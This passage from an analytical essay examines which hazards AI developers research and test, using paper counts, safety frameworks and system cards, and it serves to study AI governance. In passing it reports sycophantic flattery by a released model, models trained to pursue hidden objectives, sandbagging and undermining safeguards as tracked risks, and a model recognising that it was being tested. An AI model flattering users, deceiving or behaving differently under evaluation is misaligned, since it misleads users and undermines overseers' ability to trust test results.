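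Obesity works the same way in their model. Suppose somebody who reasons correctly starts out 60% confident that sugary drinks lead to obesity and 40% confident that inactivity does. A rise in obesity is evidence for both, so learning of it raises her confidence to about 77% and 52%. If honest research then convinces her that inactivity is certainly a cause, her confidence that sugary drinks are a cause falls to about 63%.

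Freeborn and O'Connor argue that she can be misled even though she is now better informed, because she has seen plenty of evidence on one cause and too little on the other. The company also has a reason to promote a cause that the public isn't yet thinking about, since new evidence about such a cause will do most to lower confidence in the product's role.

They describe two variants. In the first, a company can promote something that supposedly prevents the harm, such as cigarette filters or the vaccine against tooth decay that the sugar industry hoped for. This usually requires exaggeration, because a remedy that really worked would remove the problem. In the second, it can publicise the harms of a policy it dislikes. For example, politicians backed by oil and gas interests have stressed the real danger that wind turbines pose to birds, while saying little about the greater harm that fossil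 fuels do to them.

### A worked example with a chatbot

Suppose a person has a breakdown after months of talking to a chatbot. Assume this happens if the product's design was enough to cause it or if an earlier illness was enough, and that these two conditions are independent. Before hearing of the breakdown, an outsider puts the probability that the design was enough at 0.6 and the probability that the illness was enough at 0.4.

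The chance that neither cause is present is 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24, so the chance of a breakdown is 0.76. Given a breakdown, the chance that the design was enough to cause it is 0.6 divided by 0.76, or about 79%.

Suppose the developer then funds sound research on mental illness among its users, and this raises the outsider's probability for the illness cause to 0.8. The chance that neither cause is present falls to 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.08, so the chance of a breakdown rises to 0.92. The probability of the design cause given a breakdown is now 0.6 / 0.92, or about 65%, which is 14 points lower than before, although nobody has studied the design.

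The research that nobody did matters as much as the research that somebody did. Suppose that an equally careful study of the design would have raised the probability of that cause from 0.6 to 0.9:

| Research the outsider has seen | Design, before the breakdown | Illness, before the breakdown | Design, given the breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.4 | 79% |
| Illness only | 0.6 | 0.8 | 65% |
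| Design only | 0.9 | 0.4 | 96% |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.8 | 92% |

An outsider who saw both studies would be 92% confident that the design was enough to cause the breakdown, while one who saw only the illness study would be 65% confident. The 27-point gap comes entirely from the study that nobody ran. That study's result might instead have favoured the developer. If it had lowered the probability of the design cause to 0.3, an outsider who saw both would be about 35% confident, and the missing research would have left the public too suspicious.

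This kind of distraction has a limit. Even if the outsider became certain that illness was enough to cause the breakdown, her confidence in the design cause would only fall back to 60%, where it started. Research on the rival cause can remove the suspicion that the breakdown added, but not the suspicion she already had.

### Which AI disputes the model fits

The model applies only when a single harm has competing possible causes. For example, a user's breakdown might have come from illness or from a product's design. Similarly, a chatbot might give dangerous instructions because users set out to trick it or because its design leads it to give such answers to anybody. In both cases, accurate research on the users could lower suspicion of the product.

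Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that technology companies have already shifted research in this way, from the design of their products to the behaviour of users. In one of their social media examples, a study by Facebook (now Meta), the company argued that users were more responsible than its algorithm for political polarisation. They also cite research, which Google, Facebook and Twitter funded or helped with, on labels that discourage people from sharing false stories. No comparable case involving a chatbot developer has been documented in the same detail, so the mechanism remains a possibility for AI.

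They add that harm from most products comes from an interaction between design and behaviour, which changes the calculation. Suppose a breakdown happens only when a vulnerable person uses a badly designed product. Every breakdown then involves both causes, so no amount of research on illness can make the design seem blameless. The same can hold in less extreme cases. If the chance of a breakdown is 10% with neither cause, 20% with either one alone and 90% with both, raising the probability of illness from 0.4 to 0.8 slightly raises the outsider's confidence that the design is at fault, from 84% to 86%.

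Research on ill users therefore distracts people from bad design if they see illness as an alternative explanation for the harm, but not if they think illness makes bad design dangerous. A study that reports only how many distressed users had an earlier diagnosis encourages the first view. If it also compared how people with the same diagnosis fared with different versions of the chatbot, it could show whether the design made a difference.

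The same doubt applies to misuse. Fraud committed with a model requires both a person who intends it and a model that will help, so evidence that there are many fraudsters is hardly a defence of the model.

### Extinction warnings and present harms

The most familiar accusation of distraction in AI is that talk of AI wiping out humanity draws attention from harms AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how people assess risks in public debate, quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

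Freeborn and O'Connor's model does not describe developers' focus on extinction risk. Human extinction and a biased hiring tool are separate harms, so evidence that AI might cause one doesn't make it less likely to cause the other. Extinction research also suggests that the product may be extremely dangerous, which makes it a poor way to divert blame from the product. The critics' better argument is that the two subjects compete for limited attention and money, and that companies are more comfortable with a distant danger than with a present one that could lead to lawsuits. Researchers can test this claim about agenda shaping without a model of rival causes.

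Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk draw attention away from AI's immediate harms. Between February and June 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. They then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, and in the later experiments also how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

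Extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, they slightly increased people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such harms. In the second, people who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests (P = 0.051). That drop did not recur in the third experiment, which was the largest. Every group in that experiment rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

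*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on LessWrong, takes this to mean that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes and Gilardi's title suggests the same, but they conclude only that they found no consistent evidence of systematic distraction. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones. The participants also read five headlines once, which is much weaker exposure than years of news coverage, and they were recruited from a paid survey site.

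Even a perfect experiment on public opinion could not show how developers divide their resources. Survey respondents can give both catastrophic and present harms a high rating, but a manager who assigns 40 of 50 researchers to catastrophic risks has ten left for everything else. Developers could therefore neglect present harms even though the public worries about them more. It is equally possible that the two kinds of work help each other. Fear of catastrophe might persuade a developer to hire safety staff it would not otherwise have hired, and some of the tools they build could also help researchers study everyday harms. To find out, outsiders would need to know how developers divide staff, computing power and data among hazards, and how those shares change when extinction is in the news.

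## Counts of what AI developers publish on safety

Developers do not disclose how they divide staff, computing power and data among hazards, so outsiders have counted their published research instead. These counts show which subjects a company writes about and how often, but not why a subject is missing.

### Companies and universities compared

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues compared Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with six universities: Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI (software that produces text, images or other material) from January 2020 to March 2025.

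Strauss and colleagues first searched titles and abstracts for terms such as "safety", "bias" and "risk", which removed about half the papers. An OpenAI language model then judged whether each remaining paper was about safety or reliability. That left 1,178 papers, which the model sorted into eight categories. When a paper's authors came from several institutions, they divided the credit, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half for OpenAI. By this measure the companies published 1,527 papers on generative AI and the universities 3,578.

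Safety and reliability made up about 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. Much of the company work was on testing or on alignment (training a model to behave as people intend). Strauss and colleagues class most of this as pre-deployment research, and say that companies have largely left research on ethics and bias to universities.

Universities, like companies, concentrate on models before release. Strauss and colleagues had two language models check the testing papers and estimated that only 15–35% dealt in any depth with models already in use. They seem to have found little difference between companies and universities.

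### Which harms companies write about

Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers, whether or not they were about safety, for words linked to eight areas in which released models could do serious harm or get a company sued. These areas account for 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies "severely neglect" the risks of deployed models, and use the finding to argue that developers should give outside researchers access to usage data. But the universities, which had no chatbot to sell, gave these areas only slightly more attention. Dividing the number of papers on each topic by each group's total output gives a more mixed picture:

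| Topic | Company papers | Share of company output | University papers | Share of university output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 | 0.6% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Misinformation | 8 | 0.5% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Finance | 9 | 0.6% | 36 | 1.0% |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 0.3% | 16 | 0.4% |
| Behavioural effects | 6 | 0.4% | 16 | 0.4% |
| Auditing and disclosure | 7 | 0.5% | 15 | 0.4% |
| Copyright | 2 | 0.1% | 3 | 0.1% |
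| Accuracy | 24 | 1.6% | 28 | 0.8% |

On the whole, the table is better explained by companies studying problems whose solutions improve their products than by companies avoiding subjects that could embarrass them or cause legal trouble. Companies published on copyright and behavioural effects at about the same rate as universities, even though developers faced nearly 30 copyright lawsuits by early 2025 and had reason not to ask whether their chatbots manipulate people. They published on accuracy at twice the universities' rate, although invented facts are a legal risk too, and lawyers have got into trouble for filing court papers that contained them. The extra papers are probably explained by the fact that a model that makes up fewer facts is easier to sell.

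Companies trail universities on medicine and misinformation. The gap in medicine may exist because Stanford, New York University and the University of Washington have medical schools, whose staff write about hospitals and clinicians. Avoidance is a more plausible explanation for the gap in misinformation, since developers' own models can produce it in bulk. But Anthropic and OpenAI have published reports on criminals and propagandists who misused their models, and some of that work may not have counted as research papers.

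Companies and universities devoted equal shares of their papers to behavioural effects. The universities published 16 such papers, mostly by people who cannot see how customers use a chatbot, and the companies, which can, published six. According to Strauss and colleagues, none of the 22 papers dealt with addiction to chatbots or with relationships that people form with them. Because the percentages show no difference, the argument that developers neglected these subjects rests on their better access to data.

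### How reliable the figures are

The differences rest on very few papers. Companies published eight papers on misinformation in just over five years, but would have published about 23 at the universities' rate. A rough significance test suggests that chance alone would produce a gap that wide about 1 time in 250. The equivalent figures are about 1 in 130 for medicine and 1 in 100 for accuracy. The gap in finance could easily be due to chance, and there is no difference worth explaining on the other four topics.

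The keyword searches can miss relevant papers, and they return many that have little to do with harm. The behavioural keywords include "addictive", "persuasion" and "sycophancy", which is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. A study of loneliness or emotional dependence that used none of the keywords would not appear. The list also includes "reward hacking", in which a model finds a loophole that earns it a high score in training, and which need not affect users. By Strauss and colleagues' own classification, only 26% of the medical papers and 38% of the behavioural ones were about safety or reliability. For example, a paper about software that drafts hospital notes could count as attention to a high-risk area.

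Some of the paper's figures are also inconsistent. Strauss and colleagues give totals of 217 university papers and 67 company papers on the eight topics, but their table adds up to 220 and 70, perhaps because a few papers match two topics. They mention 57 university papers on medicine, but the table lists 53. They write that universities' lead in medicine and misinformation widens to "3 or 5 times", but their counts show a lead of about six times.

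The total of 9,439 is also odd. Strauss and colleagues list 6,104 university papers and 2,157 company papers as "all" generative AI research, which makes 8,261. Adding the 1,178 safety papers gives 9,439, so either the label is wrong or every safety paper is counted twice. Double counting would make the totals too large and the shares based on them too small. Without it, safety and reliability would make up about 20% of company papers and 14% of university papers, instead of 16% and 12%. The shares in the table would also rise slightly, but the comparison would not reverse.

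The larger problem is that Microsoft and Google DeepMind, which in this count includes the rest of Google, produced 88% of the company papers, while OpenAI and Anthropic together produced 8%. The table therefore gives little information about two of the developers whose choices matter most. It also omits OpenAI's paper on training models with human feedback, which had about 13,000 citations, when all the OpenAI papers in the data had fewer than 18,000 combined.

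Strauss and colleagues also left out system cards, where developers report much of their testing, and their data stop in March 2025. Anyone who wants to know how a developer treats a particular hazard today would need system cards and more recent data.

### Choices within research on extreme risks

An older count gives more detail on the developers that Strauss and colleagues' table barely covers. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) examined 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They included only technical work on building models that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or allow large-scale misuse, and excluded work on models already in use. Their count therefore shows which extreme harms the companies chose to study, but not whether they neglect everyday ones.

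Research on better ways to train models with human feedback made up 39% of the papers. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to translate the numbers inside a model into concepts people can understand, made up 24%. Work on making models behave reliably with unusual inputs accounted for 13%, and tests for dangerous abilities for 11%. Power-seeking and honesty made up 4% each, and removing dangerous knowledge from models and designing them to be safe from the start made up 3% each. One paper studied deliberately misaligned models. None dealt mainly with risks from several AI systems interacting or with ways to contain a model that its developer does not trust.

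Because companies keep some research private, Delaney and colleagues also considered three incentives a company might have to work on each topic: improving its reputation, complying with regulation, and making its models more useful. Human feedback does well on all three. It makes a chatbot less likely to insult a customer or produce illegal content, and although it began as a safety technique, it also made models much more helpful.

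AI companies have little incentive to study deliberately misaligned models. Researchers train such a model to deceive people, for example, and then test whether safety methods can correct it, much as biologists study a disease in mice. Delaney and colleagues argued that publicity about this work could alarm people, and that the findings could give governments better evidence for regulation. A company that had shown how its products might be unsafe would also be more likely to lose a negligence case. Because the models are simpler than the company's best ones, the research would do little to improve its products.

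Delaney and colleagues therefore predicted that companies' incentives to do such research would not grow much, though they thought Anthropic might continue because its researchers had pioneered it. Anthropic did continue, and in March 2025 it published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, in which its researchers trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and challenged other teams to discover it. In June 2025 OpenAI published research in which it trained models on incorrect advice in narrow subjects, such as health, and studied why they then misbehaved in unrelated ones.

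The Anthropic paper fits the exception that Delaney and colleagues allowed for, but the OpenAI research does not. Two publications can't show how much effort either company now puts into the subject, and a category that started with one paper grows quickly in proportional terms. But they show that fear of regulation and lawsuits did not stop developers from producing this kind of evidence. Delaney and colleagues may have been right about the incentives but overestimated their effect. They left companies' values out of their analysis because they could not tell how values would affect the choice of topics and suspected that profit would come to matter more. They noted, however, that all three companies were founded partly to reduce large-scale risks from AI.

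An earlier version of *IAPS Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* had to be corrected because faulty code had left out relevant papers. In a LessWrong discussion of the report, a commenter called paper-counting "crude" because it ignores how good the papers are and misses useful work that never becomes a paper. That is a fair criticism of every count here. A developer that spends a year on one careful trial with its users will look less interested in safety than one that publishes ten short papers on benchmark scores.

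### Newer counts, including system cards

Counts published since late 2025 use different methods from Strauss and colleagues, so they can't extend that series, but one of them covers system cards. Chalkidis and Søgaard (*Brainrot*, 2026) searched the system cards and technical reports of seven model families, including GPT, Gemini and Claude, from 2022 to 2025. Discrimination, hate speech, and violent, sexual and illegal content appeared from the start. Cybersecurity and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons received more attention in the last two of those years. Mental health and the loss of human skills received very little attention throughout.

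A topic counted if a document discussed it, reported testing for it or stated an intention to reduce it. Because this bar was low, a mention is weak evidence that a developer did anything about a topic, but a developer that never mentioned it probably gave it little thought, at least in public.

Chalkidis and Søgaard found the same gap at the leading AI conferences. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, more than 2,000 were about safety and ten were about cognitive or mental health. Two of the ten dealt with addiction, and none with deskilling, which is losing an ability by leaving the work to a machine. University researchers write many of these papers, so the gap is not limited to developers.

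AI conferences mainly show what computer scientists find interesting, because psychologists and doctors mostly publish in their own journals. *Whose Safety?* (2026) has this bias. It counts research on safety, ethics and race among 69,290 papers at ten venues, but only 2.5% of the papers come from conferences on ethics and society. The rest come from machine learning and language processing venues.

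The new counts also complicate the claim that companies have left bias to universities. If discrimination has been a main concern in developers' documents since 2022, companies may test for it and report the results in system cards without writing papers about it. Vocabulary may also explain part of the difference, since a company can study unfair treatment of customers without using the word "ethics". *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) covers 424 web articles and 180 publications by OpenAI and finds that the language of safety and risk dominates both, while ethics is marginal. The web articles especially use "AI safety" for many different concerns.

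The same terms divide researchers more generally. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) classifies 6,442 papers by their keywords, placing 44.6% in safety alone, 45.9% in ethics alone, and only 9.5% in both. Developers therefore have about as large a literature to draw on for ethics as for safety, but a search that uses only one set of terms will miss much of the other.

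*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) estimates the share of each developer's publications that are about safety, without separating the hazards. A blogger had a language model judge this from the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers. The share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and falling clearly at Anthropic. The blogger admits that the posts and papers are not comparable, because a post on a company's front page means something different from an entry in an index of papers. Anthropic may also have kept up its safety research while publishing more about its products.

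*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a count of about 2,300 papers posted on LessWrong in 2026, shows that developers' totals depend heavily on the rule for assigning credit. Google DeepMind appears on 107 of the papers if any author's affiliation counts, ahead of OpenAI with 74 and Anthropic with 51. If only the organisation that led the work counts, DeepMind has 42, fewer than Mila, a research institute, or MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. Company staff evidently help with a lot of research led by others. That help could spread a developer's priorities or simply reflect experts' generosity with their time.

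### Whether universities are a fair comparison

Comparing companies with universities assumes that university researchers choose their topics independently. Hernandez-Garcia, Volokhova and colleagues (2025) doubt this in *Irresponsible AI*, a review that argues for reducing big technology companies' influence on the field. They cite research showing that papers with an author from such a company rose from 13% of the total at two leading machine learning conferences in 2008–09 to 47% in 2018–19. In the United States and Canada, 70% of new PhDs in AI-related fields went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Seven of the twelve board members of NeurIPS, one of the two conferences, had corporate affiliations in 2025.

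Direct funding is much less common than shared authorship. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* covers 49,811 papers at ten AI conferences and identifies funders from the acknowledgements. Companies funded about 10% of the papers from 2018 to 2022, and the annual share fell from 11% in 2020 to 9% in 2022. These are minimum figures because disclosure is incomplete and often omits help such as computing power.

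Company-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with none. By one measure, 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded papers. But the overall correlation between type of funding and citations was weak, at 0.133. The paper reports this as funding accounting for 13.3% of the variation in citations, but that proportion is the square of the correlation, which is less than 2%.

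There is also little evidence that company-funded research is insular. Company-funded papers cited one another about 2% more than average, while papers with other funding, or with none, cited their own group at rates even further above average. The data end in 2022, before chatbots became a mass product.

If companies influence what universities study, Strauss and colleagues' comparison will underestimate agenda shaping, because the difference between the two groups shrinks as university researchers follow companies' priorities more closely, even as the gap in public knowledge grows. But similar figures for the two groups could equally mean that both found the same problems interesting or easy to work on.

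### Why developers choose these topics

Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and an "x-risk" ideology, meaning a preoccupation with risks to humanity's survival. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five causes, including legal compliance and the ease of studying some harms, but say their list relies heavily on their own impressions. The main explanations are commercial interest, conviction about extreme risks, feasibility and legal duty, and each explains part of the pattern.

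Companies clearly favour safety research that also improves their products. Human feedback made up the largest share of the papers Delaney and colleagues reviewed, and companies outpaced universities most on accuracy. It is harder to show that companies avoid research that could hurt them. Strauss and colleagues argue that avoidance would be rational, because detailed logs can reveal bias or manipulation that companies would not want to publicise. But on copyright, the topic with the most obvious legal risk, companies had two papers and universities had three, which does not settle the question.

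Commercial interest can also reduce publication after the research is done. Google DeepMind's output of papers on generative AI fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and Strauss and colleagues cite a *Financial Times* report that the company had slowed its releases to keep a competitive edge. Delaying findings in this way is a form of suppression, even if the motive was to deny rivals useful results. A count of papers would show the same drop if the company had lost interest in the subject.

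Conviction better explains research that brings a company little obvious benefit. Anthropic published about two-thirds of the interpretability papers in Delaney and colleagues' count, and they suggest that its values and history may be the reason. The research on deliberately misaligned models also fits this explanation, though it could have a commercial motive too, since it may help a company recruit researchers who worry about such risks. Conviction can't explain much of Strauss and colleagues' table, because OpenAI and Anthropic wrote so few of the papers in it.

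Developers can leave the same gap in public knowledge because they sincerely believe the worst dangers are still to come or because they cynically want to avoid lawsuits, and the remedy depends on the reason. Protection from liability might persuade a cautious company to study its users, but it would do little to persuade a manager who thinks such studies distract from preventing catastrophe.

Some harms are also easier to study than others. Chalkidis and Søgaard point out that hateful or violent text is visible in a single answer, so researchers can collect examples and build automatic tests. Dependence on a chatbot develops over many conversations and is hard to recognise early. This helps explain why universities have also neglected it, but it is a weaker excuse for developers, who have the conversation logs. Anthropic has built Clio, a tool for analysing how people use its Claude app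 while protecting their privacy, which suggests that at least some of this research is technically possible. Privacy is still an obstacle, and logs alone can't show whether a user has become lonelier.

Legal duties probably explain more about system cards than about research papers. Chalkidis and Søgaard argue that companies prioritize risks that existing law covers, such as discrimination and illegal content, and those risks appear earliest in developers' documents. Delaney and colleagues expected regulation to encourage safety testing, and pointed to the European Union's AI Act. But the Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models did not begin to apply until August 2025, after both counts of papers end. Companies may have prepared in advance, but these duties are unlikely to have been the main influence on the papers counted.

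Fear of lawsuits can also discourage research, so a cautious company might test thoroughly for the hazards that regulators name and learn as little as possible about the others.

Research on deliberately misaligned models helps distinguish between explanations for what developers study. Commercial caution and fear of liability were reasons to avoid this research, conviction was a reason to do it, and developers did it. The number of papers on emotional dependence on chatbots stayed near zero, but this doesn't show which reason was responsible, because any one of several might have been enough. The research could embarrass a company, it has little to do with human extinction, it is slow and difficult, and for most of the period no law required it.

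## Which hazards safety frameworks and release tests cover

Paper counts show what a developer's researchers wrote about, but safety frameworks and system cards are better evidence of what the company decided to look for. The public gets no regular results on hazards that these documents leave out.

### The hazards each company tracks

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published frameworks. They differ in detail, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind both name dangerous abilities and set levels at which a model would need stronger safeguards. OpenAI calls its levels High and Critical. This table lists the hazards in each company's framework:

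| Company | Framework | Date of version | Hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | April 15, 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 | April 17, 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated machine learning research and misalignment |
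| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; automated AI research; high-stakes misalignment |

The first row comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and OpenAI used the same three categories when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The second row comes from Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. In the third row, the version and date come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and the hazards are those Anthropic tested for under that policy, as reported in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8. Self-improvement and automated research both refer to models that speed up the building of better models, perhaps faster than people can supervise.

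None of the rows covers emotional dependence, discrimination, job losses or the copying of protected text. OpenAI's criteria make it hard for these hazards to qualify. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a danger qualifies only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The harm from a chatbot that made a million people slightly lonelier over two years would not meet several of these conditions, even if it were large in total.

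Requiring a danger to be measurable is a little circular, since a hazard nobody has learned to measure can't qualify for the tests that would measure it. OpenAI partly deals with this through a second list, of "research categories", for which it is still developing tests. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* names five: acting independently over long periods, deliberately doing badly on tests, self-replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological threats. These too concern catastrophe or loss of control.

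Developers also work on hazards outside their frameworks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes extra safeguards on Fable against high-risk uses in cybersecurity, a hazard not listed in Anthropic's row of the table. The frameworks matter because they specify in advance which test results will oblige the company to act.

### Two opposite decisions on persuasion

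OpenAI's first safety framework, from December 2023, included persuasion as a risk category. The company tested its models for persuasion and in 2024 rated GPT-4o, then its main model, a medium risk in that category. Version 2 of the framework dropped the category. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation as a critical risk.

OpenAI said it would handle persuasion outside the framework, through its Model Spec (the published rules for how its models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of people who misuse its products. This doesn't fully explain why it moved the work. One possible reason, inferred from the five conditions, is that influence on opinion is gradual, people can change their minds back, and it is hard to trace thousands of deaths to it.

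Five months later, Google DeepMind made the opposite change. Version 3.0 of its framework, published on September 22, 2025, added a critical level for harmful manipulation, which covers models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. According to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*, the company said it made the addition to put into practice its earlier research on how generative AI manipulates people. A representative told Axios that the company had developed a new set of tests, some with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

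OpenAI and DeepMind were building similar products for similar customers, so their different approaches to persuasion were probably a matter of judgement. Difficulty can't explain the difference, since OpenAI had already run persuasion tests and DeepMind was expanding its own. OpenAI's change also affected what evidence would be collected. An investigation of misuse can catch a propagandist who breaks the rules, but it doesn't measure how strongly a new model sways an ordinary reader, as a test before release would.

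Even DeepMind's category covers only cases where people use a model to manipulate others, so it excludes a chatbot that flatters its own user when nobody intended it to.

### The flattering update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025, ten days after publishing version 2 of its framework. The update made the model noticeably sycophantic, and users posted examples of it praising bad ideas. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days later, and on May 2 it published a post explaining what had gone wrong.

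OpenAI had changed how it trained the model, among other things by adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like agreement, and OpenAI thought the combined changes had weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The new version did well on standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the good test and trial results. Its staff were already researching sycophancy and emotional reliance, but that work was not part of the release process, which had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI later called the launch a mistake and promised to add tests for sycophancy.

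No finding was withheld here in the ordinary sense, although managers did overrule a warning. The four checks for undone science give a fairly clear result:

- **Demand from outside.** This is the weakest point. Researchers had published studies of sycophancy for more than two years, and OpenAI's own Model Spec told models to avoid it, but there was little public pressure for a release test until the update went wrong.
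- **Feasibility.** OpenAI could have done the work, since it reported a sycophancy test in the system card for GPT-5 that August.
- **Advantage.** Only OpenAI had the update before release, and only OpenAI could see the trial results.
- **Interest.** A flattering model scored better with users, so the company had a reason not to look hard for the fault. Its own explanation, that promising research had not yet reached the release team, is just as plausible, and companies with no motive at all make the same mistake.

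OpenAI therefore left the research unfinished, but with so little outside demand a strict reading of the definition would miss the case.

In October 2025, OpenAI published its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* alongside a post estimating how many of its users show signs of crisis. The addendum introduced one set of test conversations for mental health and another for emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it.

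### What OpenAI tested in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3, shows how far this had gone a year later:

| Hazard | Main tests | Compared with | Outside testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Six benchmarks; supervised attempts to break into a browser and an operating system | OpenAI's Critical threshold | Irregular |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Eight current tests and two that OpenAI is retiring | Scores based on experts' results or judgement | SecureBio |
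| AI self-improvement | Five benchmarks | OpenAI's High threshold | None named |
| Misalignment | Tests of rule-breaking and deception; 54,218 simulated coding tasks | Earlier models | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research |
| Self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance | Difficult conversations drawn from real use; long chats with simulated users | GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model | None named |
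| Harm to teenagers | Six categories of difficult conversations | GPT-5.6 Sol | None named |
| Factual errors | Conversations that users had flagged as wrong | GPT-5.6 Sol | None named |

OpenAI put far more work into the first two rows than into the fifth and sixth. In the browser test, Astra worked for 29 hours to find unknown flaws and build a working attack, then took 12 more to adapt it to the official release. Irregular, a security company, gave Astra 226 of its own problems, and Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. For biology, OpenAI based its warning levels partly on human scores, including those of 19 scientists on one test and 12 on another. It also tested the safeguards against both kinds of misuse with automated attacks, one measured portion of which used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours.

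OpenAI does study emotional reliance, but less extensively. A program plays a troubled user in a long conversation, adapting to Astra's replies, and OpenAI reports the share of Astra's messages that comply with its policies. It ran the same kind of test for mental health and self-harm, and says Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas. A separate test checks whether the model notices a risk of self-harm or violence that no single message reveals. OpenAI also uses a system that combines warning signs from several conversations.

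OpenAI trained Astra not to engage in romantic role-play with users it believes to be under 18 or present itself to them as a substitute for real relationships. ChatGPT also prompts teenagers to take breaks from long sessions. OpenAI says Astra shouldn't encourage a user of any age to form an exclusive or dependent relationship with it.

These tests measure what the model writes, but not how it affects the person reading it. A simulated user can't become lonelier, and every message could comply with the policy while a real user spent six hours a day with the chatbot and stopped seeing friends. Biology tests have a similar weakness, since answering questions about laboratory work isn't the same as building a weapon, but OpenAI also draws on earlier studies of whether models help people with hands-on laboratory work. The card cites no comparable study of real users for emotional reliance.

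A biology score above the warning level can move a model into a category with stronger safeguards, but OpenAI gives no such level for emotional reliance and reports only whether the model did better than the last one. It released two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on September 22, after finding no statistically significant difference from their predecessors on the emotional reliance test. The release may have been safe, but the published figures can't show that, because OpenAI built the test from cases its older models handled badly and says the error rates don't represent ordinary use.

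The main part of the card has no section on sycophancy, persuasion or bias. Sycophancy embarrassed OpenAI in April 2025 and had its own test in the GPT-5 card that August, but had no section thirteen months later. OpenAI may still test for it without publishing the result, or may have made it part of other tests. Outsiders can't tell, so they can't check whether the fault has returned.

Chalkidis and Søgaard found that bias has the longer history in developers' documents, and its absence shows that developers can come to pay less attention to a harm that is already occurring.

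### Anthropic's release tests

At least some of Anthropic's system cards cover users' wellbeing. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) lists wellbeing evaluations alongside tests of safeguards, honesty and alignment. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) includes sycophancy in its alignment tests.

How a company classifies a hazard affects who works on it. If sycophancy counts as misalignment, it falls to a team that Anthropic already considers essential, and it can be tested alongside deception and sabotage. A harm with no such connection, like deskilling, needs its own staff and someone to advocate for it. This would help explain why Chalkidis and Søgaard found so little about deskilling in developers' documents.

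Release tests probably can't settle such questions, because a company tests a model for days or weeks before release, and skills or friendships take longer than that to fade. Testing time can be very short even for the hazards that developers take most seriously. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with Astra. In 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra showed signs of knowing that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way. To its credit, OpenAI published that conclusion in its system card.

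### How the law defines the hazards

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to explain how its practices match new legal requirements. The framework names California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. Both define the dangers that developers must consider, and their definitions resemble the companies' own lists.

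The European code, finished in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety applies to the most powerful models and specifies four risks that signatories must always assess:

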